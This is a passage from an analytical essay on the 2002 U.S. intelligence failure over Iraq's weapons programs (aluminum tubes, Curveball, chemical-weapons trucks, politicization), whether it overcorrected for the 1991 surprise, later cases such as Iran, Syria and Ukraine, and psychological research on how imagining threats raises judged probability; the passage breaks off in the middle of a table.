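The CIA found support at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose analysts were the government's experts on conventional weapons. They judged it "highly unlikely" that tubes of this material and precision were for rockets, which made CIA analysts more confident. But the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket. Iraq had declared in 1996 that it made the rocket from the same alloy, and the tubes it was now seeking had exactly the same dimensions as the earlier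 rocket tubes, including wall thickness. The Energy Department had published the measurements in August 2001.

One CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. In early September 2002 the agency rejected the idea on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. The Robb-Silberman commission called this a textbook example of closing off an investigation too early.

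All the agencies agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge. The CIA stressed this agreement when it told senior officials about the dispute. Many analysts there and at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) inferred Iraq's intent from what the tubes could do, and came to see them as proof that Iraq had restarted its program. In the NIE, most agencies described Iraq's pursuit of the tubes, along with other equipment, as "compelling evidence".

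The analysts needed to know how well each use explained the order. Suppose a centrifuge program would choose tubes of exactly these dimensions one time in a hundred, and a program to make more Nasser 81 rockets would choose them half the time. An analyst who had thought the two uses equally likely should then put the chance of centrifuges at about 2%. Even an analyst who had been 90% sure of centrifuges should come down to about 15%. That the tubes could work in a centrifuge means only that the chance is above zero.

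Other details also fitted rockets better than centrifuges. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which tested the tubes for the CIA, found that using them to enrich uranium was possible but inefficient. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to make one bomb a year, but it was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Energy Department pointed out that no country seeking a bomb this way had ever run that many centrifuges. An army that fires rockets by the thousand might well want that many tubes. Analysts who thought the tubes were for centrifuges cited the "high" price Iraq was willing to pay, up to $17.50 a tube, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for tubes made to looser standards.

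The centrifuge theory had some evidence behind it. CIA analysts argued that Iraq would build what it could, even if the design was old and inefficient, and the only centrifuges it had built without much foreign help had aluminum rotors. The precision Iraq demanded also seemed excessive for a rocket. After the war, investigators found that Iraq had made earlier rockets from cruder tubes and was accepting lower-quality ones from its own factories. They concluded that engineers under a demanding and feared boss had tightened the specifications in the hope of making the rockets more accurate. The Energy Department had suggested a similar explanation, that inexperienced engineers often ask for too much precision when they copy a foreign design.

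Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets. Army analysts dismissed this as "a poorly disguised cover story", and the CIA told senior officials that Iraq had invented the story to hide a nuclear purpose. Analysts had good reason to distrust Iraqi statements, but distrust only justified ignoring the explanation. It would have been evidence for centrifuges only if Iraq was more likely to say "rockets" when the tubes were for centrifuges than when they really were for rockets. Iraq had also declared the matching tubes five years before the dispute began, so it would have had to prepare a cover story by then.

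The NIE also made the agencies look more united than they were. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It cited Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and other equipment, its reassembled nuclear staff, activity at suspect sites and reports that it was seeking uranium in Africa. The CIA and the DIA did not think those signs were enough without the tubes. A reader who trusted the Energy Department on the tubes and the CIA on everything else would therefore have found the evidence insufficient. The State Department's intelligence bureau came close to that position. Readers could not tell from the phrase "most agencies" that the majority disagreed about its reasons.

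### Curveball

In the 1990s, analysts thought that Iraq could have biological weapons. In the 2002 estimate, they wrote that it did have them, and this change depended largely on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He was talking to a foreign intelligence service, which passed his statements to the DIA's human intelligence branch but would not let Americans question him. The branch sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. He said that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile facilities and that one of them had begun production as early as 1997.

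Analysts grew more certain as the reports accumulated. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but added that they could not confirm it. In October 2001 CIA analysts stated that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three such agents. A year later the NIE attributed its claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources, who were Curveball and three others who had each supplied a single report. One of the three was an Iraqi linked to an exile group, the Iraqi National Congress. The DIA had declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but never recalled his report, so analysts were using it again by July. Another of the three took back his story in October 2003.

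A hundred reports from one man are no more reliable than he is, but they can look like confirmation. Intelligence reports often did not show whether they came from the same source. The Robb-Silberman commission found the same problem in the president's daily briefings, where a steady run of items on one topic seemed to corroborate each other. Allied services also shared reports without saying where they came from, so several governments could believe the same informant and be reassured that they agreed.

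Several people had doubts about Curveball before the war.

| When | Reason for doubt | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | An American officer who met him noticed a bad hangover and excellent English, although the foreign service had said that he spoke none | CIA analysts knew of the officer's concern about his drinking but kept their confidence in him |
| Early 2001 | The foreign service could not find him and called him "out of control" | The CIA did not tell analysts at other agencies |
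| 2001 | Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route that he said the trailers used | Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites |
| April 2002 | A second foreign service believed much of his story but thought some of his behavior typical of fabricators | Analysts still found his technical details convincing |
| September or October 2002 | A representative of the first service told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be making it up | The division chief told colleagues but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed that there were other sources |
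| December 2002 | The division chief's subordinate argued that nobody had properly checked him | The official who had called the meeting relied on the analyst who defended him |
| January 2003 | The CIA's station abroad warned that nobody had been able to verify his reports | His claims stayed in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations |

The analyst who defended Curveball in December said that his information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. American contractors had built a working version of Curveball's design, but this showed only that someone could build such a laboratory. The analyst's opponent at the meeting pointed out that the corroboration proved only that Curveball had been to the places he described, and that he could have learned some of the rest from public sources.

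No one took responsibility for deciding whether Curveball was honest. The DIA's human intelligence officers saw themselves as a "conduit" and left analysts to judge whether a source was credible. Analysts could check whether his story was plausible and consistent, but not whether he had the access he claimed. When CIA operations officers objected, their superior told them the matter was for analysts, according to the officer who had argued against Curveball in December.

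The objections also became milder as they moved up the chain of command. In a memo summarizing the December meeting, an aide to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, listed five reasons to believe Curveball and played down the doubts. The division chief says he warned McLaughlin in person before Powell's speech and told George Tenet by phone the night before it that the reporting had problems. McLaughlin does not remember any such meeting, and Tenet denies that they discussed Curveball. The commission was confident that McLaughlin heard of the doubts in some form, but found no evidence that anyone at the top of the CIA passed them to Powell, who had spent days trying to remove weak material from his speech. Powell also used the report from the known fabricator. A DIA official who knew about the fabricator attended two of the meetings to check the speech but did not realize the report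 came from him.

Investigators in Iraq later learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said his office started the secret program. Travel records confirmed that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have been at a production site where an accident killed 12 workers. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports that May.

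### Trucks, maps and forged letters

The NIE's judgment about chemical weapons depended mainly on satellite pictures of trucks. Early in 2002, analysts estimated that Iraq had between 10 and 100 metric tons of chemical agents, based on gaps in its accounts of what it had destroyed. From March on, they saw tanker trucks at ammunition depots. The trucks were of a type Iraq had used to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. In the NIE, analysts raised the range to between 100 and 500 tons and wrote that Iraq had added much of it in the past year.

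The analysts took the trucks as a sign that Iraq was moving chemical weapons, inferred from the number of shipments that its army already had them, and concluded that Iraq must have resumed production. The Robb-Silberman commission called this "layering", building one judgment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. If each of the three steps had a 70% chance of being right, assuming that the previous one was, the whole argument would have only a 34% chance. The first step was wrong. Such trucks can also be used to carry water or fight fires, and at one of the most suspicious sites the activity turned out to be ordinary maintenance and supply work.

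Even the increase in activity may not have been real. The United States had begun photographing suspected weapons sites much more often in March 2002, the same month analysts began to see more trucks. Some of the depots had rarely appeared in earlier pictures, so no one could tell whether they had always been as busy. Many analysts did not know that the sites were being photographed more often.

Curveball's reports also affected the judgment about chemical weapons. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq had little of a chemical program. Then Curveball's reports persuaded them that Iraq was hiding biological weapons, and they reasoned that it was probably hiding chemical ones too. Part of the confidence in both judgments, which seemed to support each other, therefore came from one fabricator.

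Analysts made a similar leap with drones. An Iraqi purchasing agent had tried to buy autopilots along with mapping software that covered the United States, and the NIE said this "strongly suggested" an interest in American targets. The agent said he had ordered the maps without understanding the package. A CIA analyst thought he was lying, because the seller's website did not offer the maps with the autopilots, but then found that an earlier version of the site had. Several colleagues wanted to soften the wording. Their concerns reached Tenet only after the agencies' leaders had finished reviewing the NIE, and he left "strongly" in because nobody had confirmed the new information.

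The best-known error, about uranium from Niger, had little effect on the NIE. A foreign intelligence service had reported that Niger agreed to sell Iraq up to 500 tons of uranium concentrate. The NIE mentioned this in its body but not in its main judgments, and the State Department's analysts called such claims "highly dubious". In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome papers that supposedly recorded the deal. State Department analysts soon doubted them, but the CIA took months to obtain and examine copies. By then Bush had said in his January 2003 State of the Union address that Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa. IAEA officials recognized the papers as forgeries as soon as they reviewed them. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

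### From a hypothesis to a presumption

All these mistakes supported the same conclusion. Analysts inferred that Iraq was probably still hiding weapons because it had used chemical weapons, had hidden a nuclear program whose size surprised them in 1991, and had never fully accounted for its stocks. The commission found that this hypothesis was reasonable but had become a presumption over the years. It wrote that analysts "shifted the burden of proof, requiring evidence that Iraq did *not* have WMD."

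Hardly any evidence could have met that standard. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable human source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its program. Before the war, several human sources said that Iraq had no banned weapons, and one explained that Iraq would never admit this because doing so would be suicidal in the Middle East. Intelligence officers tended to treat such statements as disinformation. In the NIE, analysts expressed high confidence that they were "not detecting portions of these weapons programs", thereby assuming that undetected portions existed.

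Analysts also failed to imagine that a threat might have gone away. In 12 years the agencies produced no paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons to escape sanctions. The senior intelligence officer for the region said it would have been very hard to publish the idea even as a red-team exercise. The commission doubted that such a paper would have changed the conclusion. The paper might still have led analysts to look harder at Curveball and the tubes, because they would have had another explanation to test the evidence against.

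Readers of the NIE could not easily tell how little evidence there was. The NIE stated twice that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program before admitting, on page 13, that analysts knew even less about the program than they had before the Gulf War. It called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning that his story was technically plausible. Some analysts also told the commission that they had leaned toward a worst-case approach because American troops might soon face whatever Iraq had. This was a defensible way to prepare soldiers, but the NIE did not disclose it. By contrast, an earlier CIA paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda said that it was a deliberately aggressive reading of the evidence.

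The public knew even less, because the unclassified version of the NIE, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), left out qualifications that were in the classified text. The classified NIE begins "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programs, and the public version drops "We judge that". Where the classified text has "We judge that we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts", the public version has "Baghdad hides large portions". It also omits the admission that followed in the classified text, that the agencies lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programs.

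### What the commission did not fault

The commission told Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* reported. It thought they should have been "less wrong" and more candid about what they did not know, but it did not blame them for suspecting that Iraq still had such weapons, or for failing to discover a secret that only a handful of Iraqis knew. It thought even a spy among Saddam's closest advisers might not have settled the matter. It also excused the mistake about Scuds, because the analysts had clearly stated that they were inferring the missiles from gaps in Iraq's accounts. It concluded that the short deadline had not substantially affected the judgments, and it found no evidence that political pressure had changed them.

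On this account, only some of the errors were threat inflation. The belief that Iraq probably kept some old chemical weapons was wrong, but it had fair support in the evidence of the time. The claims about centrifuges and mobile laboratories went well beyond the evidence, even judged by what was known then. Energy Department analysts had correctly identified the tubes by 2001, and the CIA had some of the objections to Curveball on file before work on the NIE began. The commission's criticism of the chemical judgment relies more on hindsight, since inspections and interviews showed what the trucks had been doing only after the war. But analysts could have known in 2002 that pictures of trucks cannot prove what is inside them.

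Ellen Laipson, vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council from 1997 to 2002, thought the commission had overlooked some of the best evidence against the starting hypothesis. In the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation*, she writes that the UN inspectors came to know Iraq better than any government did, and that in the middle and late 1990s they began to doubt that large stocks remained. She says American analysts had little new information to contradict the inspectors, but assumed a UN body could not be as tough-minded as they were. If she is right, analysts should have been losing confidence in the hypothesis for years before 2002. But the commission reported that most inspectors also believed Saddam had kept his weapons programs, and when the inspectors left Iraq in 1998, they still could not account for all the weapons it had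 once made.

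## Was the Iraq error an overcorrection for earlier surprises?

In November 1990, two months before the Gulf War, U.S. intelligence agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated program. After the war they learned that Iraq had been trying several ways of enriching uranium. *Case Study*, by the Robb-Silberman commission, recounts that Iraq's work went "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization." The commission thought this discovery greatly influenced the agencies' judgments through the early 1990s and afterward. If analysts were so determined not to miss another hidden program that they saw one that did not exist, the 2002 estimate was an overcorrection.

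### Reasons to expect another surprise

Analysts learned from the 1991 discovery that failing to detect a program in Iraq did not mean much. This lesson was sound, and Bayes' rule shows roughly how much it could change an estimate. Suppose analysts think a secret program is as likely as not and believe they would detect one 90% of the time. If they find nothing, they should put the chance of a program at about 9%. If they then learn that they would detect one only 30% of the time, they should raise that estimate to 41%. Analysts therefore had good reason to worry more about Iraq after 1991, even without any sign that it was rebuilding.

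By the same reasoning, they should have worried less as United Nations inspectors searched the country. If inspectors had a 60% chance of finding a surviving program and found none, the 41% probability would fall to 22%.

The Joint Intelligence Committee, which issues the British government's agreed assessments, progressively lowered its estimates of Iraq's capabilities until 1994 or 1995, but then grew more suspicious again. This finding comes from Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on Iraq, which is quoted in Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry (2016). In his press statement, which appears in the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004), Butler connected the change with the defection of Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programs. After Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995, Iraq admitted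 to work it had been hiding.

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq became more cooperative after Kamel's defection and gave a fuller account of its nuclear work, but that the documents Iraq released only confirmed inspectors' fears that it was still hiding weapons. Kamel told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons on his orders. Admitting to past lies makes a government's later denials less credible, but a government that really had given up its weapons would have had to make the same admission before anyone could believe it.

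The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. In 1999, American analysts wrote that they had no specific evidence of a revived nuclear program, but that Iraq now had more opportunity to start one. After September 11, according to the Robb-Silberman commission, the agencies felt obliged to report even fairly unlikely threats. The National Intelligence Council, which oversees NIEs, later said that analysts became concerned in 2002 that they might be facing "a surprise similar to the one in 1991."

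The council wrote this in hindsight, and fear of repeating an old mistake is a more comfortable explanation than careless work. But outside reviewers reached similar conclusions. Butler found that British judgments tended to be "too influenced by past underestimates" as well as by Iraq's record of deceit. *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* (Colby and Baker, 2014) quotes Laurence Silberman as saying that the American agencies had relied on presumptions "based on what they had seen in 1991". The two reviews were not fully independent, since Silberman and his colleagues drew on Butler's report.

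### Ten years of restraint

The commission's history of analysts' judgments shows that they did not see a revived nuclear program until around 2002. If the 1991 surprise had been enough to make them see one, we would expect them to have done so much earlier.

| Date | American judgment about Iraq's nuclear program |
|---|---|
| 1993 | Iraq would speed up its work if sanctions ended, especially if inspections stopped too |
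| 1994 | Iraq was determined to rebuild in secret, most likely with centrifuges, but had not begun |
| October 1997 | No firm evidence of rebuilding; Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but analysts could not tell whether that period had already begun |
| 1999 | Still no specific evidence of rebuilding |
| December 2000 | Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps toward rebuilding |
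| October 2002 | Iraq was rebuilding and would probably have a weapon before the end of the decade, though that was unlikely before 2007 to 2009 |

For nearly a decade, analysts who remembered 1991 suspected Iraq's intentions without claiming that it had a program, keeping what Iraq might do separate from what it was probably doing. They changed their judgment only after learning of the aluminum tubes in March 2001, and analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) said they would not have changed it otherwise.

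The tubes were therefore the immediate cause, but the earlier surprise may have shaped how analysts interpreted them. By 1994 analysts had predicted that Iraq would choose centrifuges and work hard to conceal them. Seven years later, the tubes could fit a centrifuge, and analysts could read Iraq's claim that they were for rockets as the concealment they had predicted. The commission writes that analysts, "chastened by the effectiveness of Iraq's deceptions before the Gulf War," took contradictory information as a sign that Iraq was still hiding its weapons.

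Analysts at the Department of Energy knew the same history, and they correctly judged that the tubes were probably for rockets. Remembering 1991 evidently did not force anyone to misread the tubes, at least not people who knew centrifuges well. But the department did worry about Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and other equipment, and the commission reports that past underestimates affected such concerns.

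The timing makes it hard to explain the error mainly by September 11. The dispute over the tubes began the spring before the attacks, and Curveball's reports had been reaching analysts since early 2000. The attacks could have made analysts more certain later, but they probably did more to change what leaders were willing to risk. The political scientist Robert Jervis (2017) made this argument about both the American and British governments in *The mother of all post-mortems*, writing that the attacks reduced leaders' tolerance for risk and made unlikely disasters more salient. He thinks leaders feared what Saddam might do in the long run and misled the public mainly about how soon it might happen. If so, September 11 chiefly lowered the threshold for action, as Cheney's one percent rule did.

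Another problem with blaming the 1991 surprise is that it concerned nuclear weapons, and the nuclear judgment was the most cautious of the main judgments in the 2002 NIE. Analysts gave it moderate confidence and recorded dissents, but they expressed high confidence, without dissent, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The contrast is even sharper in the British record. Butler was impressed by the committee's nuclear assessments through 1998, in which it considered alternative hypotheses and openly corrected earlier mistakes. But he found that in its chemical and biological assessments, the committee applied a different "burden of proof" to Iraq's declarations and leaned toward the worst case.

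Analysts assessed Iraq's nuclear program better than its chemical and biological weapons. If they had learned only to watch for hidden nuclear programs, they should have made their worst mistakes about nuclear weapons. Their record fits better with a broader lesson, that Iraq hides things and a search that finds nothing proves little. That lesson would mislead them most about chemical and biological weapons, which a country can make with ordinary civilian equipment. It would also help explain why British suspicions rose after 1995 and not after 1991. But nuclear programs are generally easier to detect, so the nuclear assessments might have been better whichever lesson analysts had learned.

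### Pressure from above

The Robb-Silberman commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgment, though many critics thought the agencies had told the White House what it wanted to hear. Every analyst the commission interviewed about the weapons estimates denied that pressure had changed their judgments. In November 2003 the CIA's ombudsman for politicization had looked into the agency's apparent delay in revising its views on Iraq and also found no evidence of politicization, which he defined to include even unintentional slanting of analysis to please policymakers. But people are not always aware of such influences, and few would readily admit to giving in to them.

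The commission also did not examine how policymakers used intelligence, which was half of the question, because the order that created it did not authorize it to. Colby and Baker say that the White House imposed this limit, and that Bush had created the commission partly to head off a congressional panel. They still consider its work independent, and note that Silberman got access to the president's daily briefings by threatening to resign. Stewart Baker had been the commission's general counsel, so he was defending his own work.

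Some of the commission's evidence suggests a subtler influence. An Energy Department analyst said his department "did not want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its program. The senior intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia described a "zeitgeist" of official concern about Iraq's weapons and a growing conviction that war was inevitable. But he also said he did not see how analysts could have reached a different conclusion with the intelligence they had.

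Paul Pillar held that post from 2000 to 2005. In *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006), he argued that the Bush administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. He compared the atmosphere to a strong wind blowing steadily in one direction, which analysts naturally bend with, even if they are unaware of it. In a 2012 article quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012), he wrote that Bush would have found the case for invasion "stood on its head" if he had read the intelligence agencies' report, the NIE. The agencies had concluded that, as long as Washington did not try to overthrow him, Saddam would probably neither attack the United States with his suspected weapons nor pass them to terrorists. Pillar shared responsibility for the agencies' work, so he had a reason to shift blame to the White House, but anyone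 can check his point about the NIE against what it said.

In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner makes the stronger claim that the American and British governments pushed their intelligence agencies to sound more certain, because leaders who have publicly committed themselves to a controversial policy want the agencies to support it visibly. This fits the last stages before the war well. Butler found that the British government decided in early 2002 to take a firmer line on Iraq without any new intelligence to prompt it, and assessments became firmer that spring and summer, though some new intelligence had also come in. But the tubes and Curveball had changed analysts' minds before either government was campaigning for war, so Rovner's argument does not fit the beginning.

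Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), former senior intelligence officers who reviewed the agencies' work under contract to the CIA, note in *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* that policymakers also questioned analysts relentlessly about links between Saddam and al-Qaeda. Analysts searched aggressively for such links but still maintained that the two had no operational relationship. On weapons, by contrast, analysts and policymakers already agreed. James Wirtz, a scholar of intelligence, similarly told Defense Media Network that he had looked for politicization in the NIE and found no evidence of it.

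The al-Qaeda case shows that analysts could resist pressure to say something they did not believe. It is much weaker evidence on whether pressure made them more confident in views they already held. Kerr and colleagues suggest that policymakers' interest may have reinforced analysts' views on weapons, and they call its effect on the quality of analysis "an open question".

### What leaders told the public

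Political motives are easier to see in public statements. In 2008 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared officials' prewar claims with the intelligence available to them. Its majority found that claims about Iraq's weapons had generally matched the agencies' estimates, though officials had often left out disagreements and doubts. The intelligence did not support their suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners, or that Saddam was ready to give terrorists weapons of mass destruction.

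The Senate examined policymakers and the intelligence agencies separately, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes, while Britain's Chilcot inquiry covered both. It found that British public statements from late 2001 onward conveyed more certainty than the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments. Ministers also tended to speak only of "weapons of mass destruction", which probably made the threat sound greater than the committee's more detailed assessments did. Before July 2002, British officials regarded Iraq as a less serious threat overall than Iran, Libya or North Korea.

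Chaim Kaufmann, who counts holding alarming intelligence to a lower standard as a sign of threat inflation, asked in a 2004 article why public debate had not exposed exaggerated claims about Iraq. He argued that a president controls secret information and that people trust him more than his critics on foreign policy. The press and the opposition did little to counter these advantages, and September 11 had made people readier to accept a new threat. His argument explains how exaggerated claims survived in public, but it explains less about why analysts were sincerely wrong in classified papers.

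### A plausible mistake

PBS (2004) reported that the Senate committee's first report, in July 2004, blamed "group think". The psychologist Irving Janis had popularized the term to describe small, close-knit groups whose members suppress doubts to preserve their unity. Janis's sense of the term does not fit this case very well, because the belief that Iraq had weapons developed over more than a decade in many separate offices, some of which fought openly about the tubes.

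Analysts certainly faced pressure to conform. Those at the CIA's weapons center told the Robb-Silberman commission that managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus. But the problem extended beyond Iraq. In an April 2004 survey, 17% of the center's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones, compared with 23% across the CIA's whole analytic directorate. Conformity can sustain a mistaken belief but does not explain how it arose.

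Other countries' intelligence services also thought Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. This counts against explanations that rely on the White House bullying its own analysts, but the services' judgments were not independent. They exchanged reports without naming the sources, and Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, recalled President Jacques Chirac of France saying that intelligence services "intoxicate each other." The 1991 discovery had also surprised all of them, so they could have agreed because they all overcorrected.

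Saddam's record of using chemical weapons and deceiving inspectors could also explain the analysts' suspicion. An analyst who had never heard of the 1991 surprise would still have suspected him of hiding something.

Jervis, who led a team that studied the failure for the CIA, argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have led them to a fundamentally different conclusion. The Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets* quotes his view that the agencies' interpretation of Saddam was "very plausible, much more so than the alternatives." Kerr and colleagues also doubt that analysts would have changed their minds if they had reexamined their assumptions. If Jervis and Kerr's group are right, analysts would have believed that Iraq had weapons even without the earlier surprises, and any overcorrection must lie in how sure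 they were. A president who assumes there are hidden weapons when told the chance is 70% should expect to be wrong six times as often as one who does so when told it is 95%.

Jervis's argument is more persuasive for October 2002 than for the months that followed. Inspectors returned to Iraq that November, and by early 2003 they were visiting suspected sites and finding no active programs. Neither the American nor the British agencies reassessed their views, which surprised Butler. Merrill's *Intelligence failures* reports the inquiry's finding that British officials never examined the hypothesis that Iraq might no longer have the weapons. Jervis conjectures that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers knew war was coming whatever they said, and had stopped doing serious, unbiased work. Analysts who had reversed the burden of proof might not have reassessed either, because they would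 have taken each empty site as more evidence that Iraq was hiding its weapons well.

### How much the surprises explain

The Iraq case clearly meets two of the conditions for an overcorrection. The agencies had missed a real threat before the Gulf War, and in 2002 they overstated what their evidence supported. They had also met a third condition, a change in the rules of evidence, by reversing the burden of proof and treating missing evidence as a sign of concealment. The CIA was still reasoning this way when it dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story.

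It is less clear that anyone adopted those habits to correct for earlier surprises. No directive after 1991 told analysts to assume the worst about Iraq, and they seem to have drawn that lesson themselves. There is good evidence that the earlier surprises were among their reasons, but much of it comes from accounts that officials and reviewers gave after the 2002 estimate proved wrong.

The hardest condition to meet is that no rival explanation does better. Saddam's conduct explains well why people believed Iraq probably had weapons, and politics explains well why the threat was exaggerated in public. The earlier surprises best explain why analysts took denials and empty searches as confirmation, which made a reasonable suspicion seem nearly certain.

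The Iraq error was probably a partial overcorrection. The surprises of 1991 and 1995 made analysts too confident, but they also had evidence that seemed to support their judgment, including the aluminum tubes and Curveball's claims. A firmer verdict would require a comparison with analysts who had the same evidence but no memory of 1991, and no such group existed.

### Did Iraq produce the opposite error?

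After the invasion, the agencies had good reason to fear another false alarm, but they also improved their methods. The Robb-Silberman commission reported that agencies collecting intelligence for an NIE now had to verify the reliability of their sources, and that recent estimates were more candid about gaps and disagreements. Better checks on sources help analysts tell real threats from false ones, so more cautious estimates after 2003 do not by themselves show that the agencies had overcorrected.

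Critics most often cite the November 2007 NIE on Iran, in which they suspected analysts were making up for Iraq. In 2005 the agencies had expressed high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. The 2007 estimate judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted the program by mid-2007. The agencies changed their judgment after obtaining new intelligence, including Iranian officials' discussions of the halt, and having a red team consider whether it was a deception. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and that only some activities had continued afterward, which broadly supports the 2007 judgment.

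The NIE's presentation did have a serious flaw. It opened with the halt and explained only in a footnote that "nuclear weapons program" did not include Iran's declared uranium enrichment, which was continuing and could eventually supply material for a bomb. Many readers were left more reassured than they should have been. The flaw is weak evidence for an overcorrection, since the main judgment was sound and the agencies also said that Iran was keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons.

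The evidence from Syria is stronger. In the spring of 2007, Israel gave the United States photographs of a secret building in the Syrian desert. American analysts had high confidence that it was a nuclear reactor, but only low confidence that it was part of a weapons program, because they could not find a plant for extracting plutonium or any work on a warhead. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, later wrote that the analysts could think of no other purpose for the reactor. In his memoir, Bush recalls telling Israel's prime minister that he could not justify an attack unless American intelligence agencies said it was a weapons program. Israel bombed the building that September, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that it had very likely been a reactor.

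In 2002, analysts had inferred an Iraqi nuclear program largely from tubes that could fit a centrifuge. Five years later they had photographs of a reactor and were much more reluctant to draw the same conclusion. Cheney, who had wanted the United States to bomb the site, wrote in his memoir that the bad intelligence on Iraq had made his colleagues wary. Analysts apparently required more evidence before they would call something a weapons program, though they believed it probably was one. But "low confidence" describes the quality of the evidence, not the chance that a judgment is true, and the missing plant was a real gap. The caution mainly affected what Bush felt able to do and did not stop anyone from recognizing the reactor.

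Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the American and British governments warned publicly for months that an attack was likely. Many people did not believe them. At a State Department briefing that month, a reporter asking for evidence reminded the spokesman of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Officials later said that memories of Iraq had made some European allies more skeptical. Germany's foreign intelligence chief was in Kyiv on the morning of the invasion and had to leave by road.

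Iraq was only one reason for the disbelief. Thierry Burkhard, France's top military officer, told *Le Monde* the following month that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. That judgment about Russian interests would have been tempting even without the Iraq war. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, played down the warnings because he feared that panic would wreck the economy.

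If the Iraq failure had made intelligence agencies afraid to warn, the effect should have been greatest in Washington and London, whose agencies had provided the estimates used to justify the war. Yet those two governments gave the clearest warnings about Ukraine. Iraq seems to have reduced their credibility more than their willingness to report a threat.

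## Why does imagining a threat make it seem likelier, and what counteracts this?

The officials in these cases were reacting to evidence, politics and blame at once, so their records cannot show the separate effect of imagining a threat. Psychologists can isolate that effect by randomly assigning people to imagine different events and then asking everyone the same question.

### Picturing an event

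Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, reported two experiments. In the first, 97 undergraduates took part shortly before the 1976 presidential election. Students who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than students who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, but imagining had no such effect on predictions of the team's record.

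Earlier researchers thought that people convince themselves by inventing reasons why an event might happen. To test this, Carroll had some students explain the outcome as well as imagine it, and their predictions did not differ from those of students who only imagined it. He attributed the results to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

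*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes similar findings. People who imagined being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe to it later. But Sherman and his coauthors argue that imagining an event can make it seem less likely if people find it hard to picture.

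If people judge a threat's likelihood by how easily they can picture it, the same habit can make them miss one threat and later exaggerate another. The planners Schelling described dismissed unfamiliar attacks partly because they could not easily picture them. After a surprise attack, everyone can picture another like it, and people may raise their estimate of its probability by more than the new evidence justifies. A technical threat that takes an hour to explain may still seem remote, even after an exercise meant to make people take it seriously.

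### How detail adds to probability

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Two descriptions of the same event can therefore get different probabilities. In their theory, a description has "support", which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, as opposed to an alternative A, is:

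P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Here s(H) is the support for H and s(A) is the support for A. The theory's central claim is that unpacking a general possibility into specific ones tends to increase its support. The details may remind people of something they had overlooked or draw attention to something they already knew.

Suppose an analyst has to judge whether terrorists will attack a port this year, and that unpacking either possibility doubles its support.

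| What the analyst compares | Support for an attack | Support for no attack | Judged probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An attack" with "no attack" | 2 | 8 | 20% |
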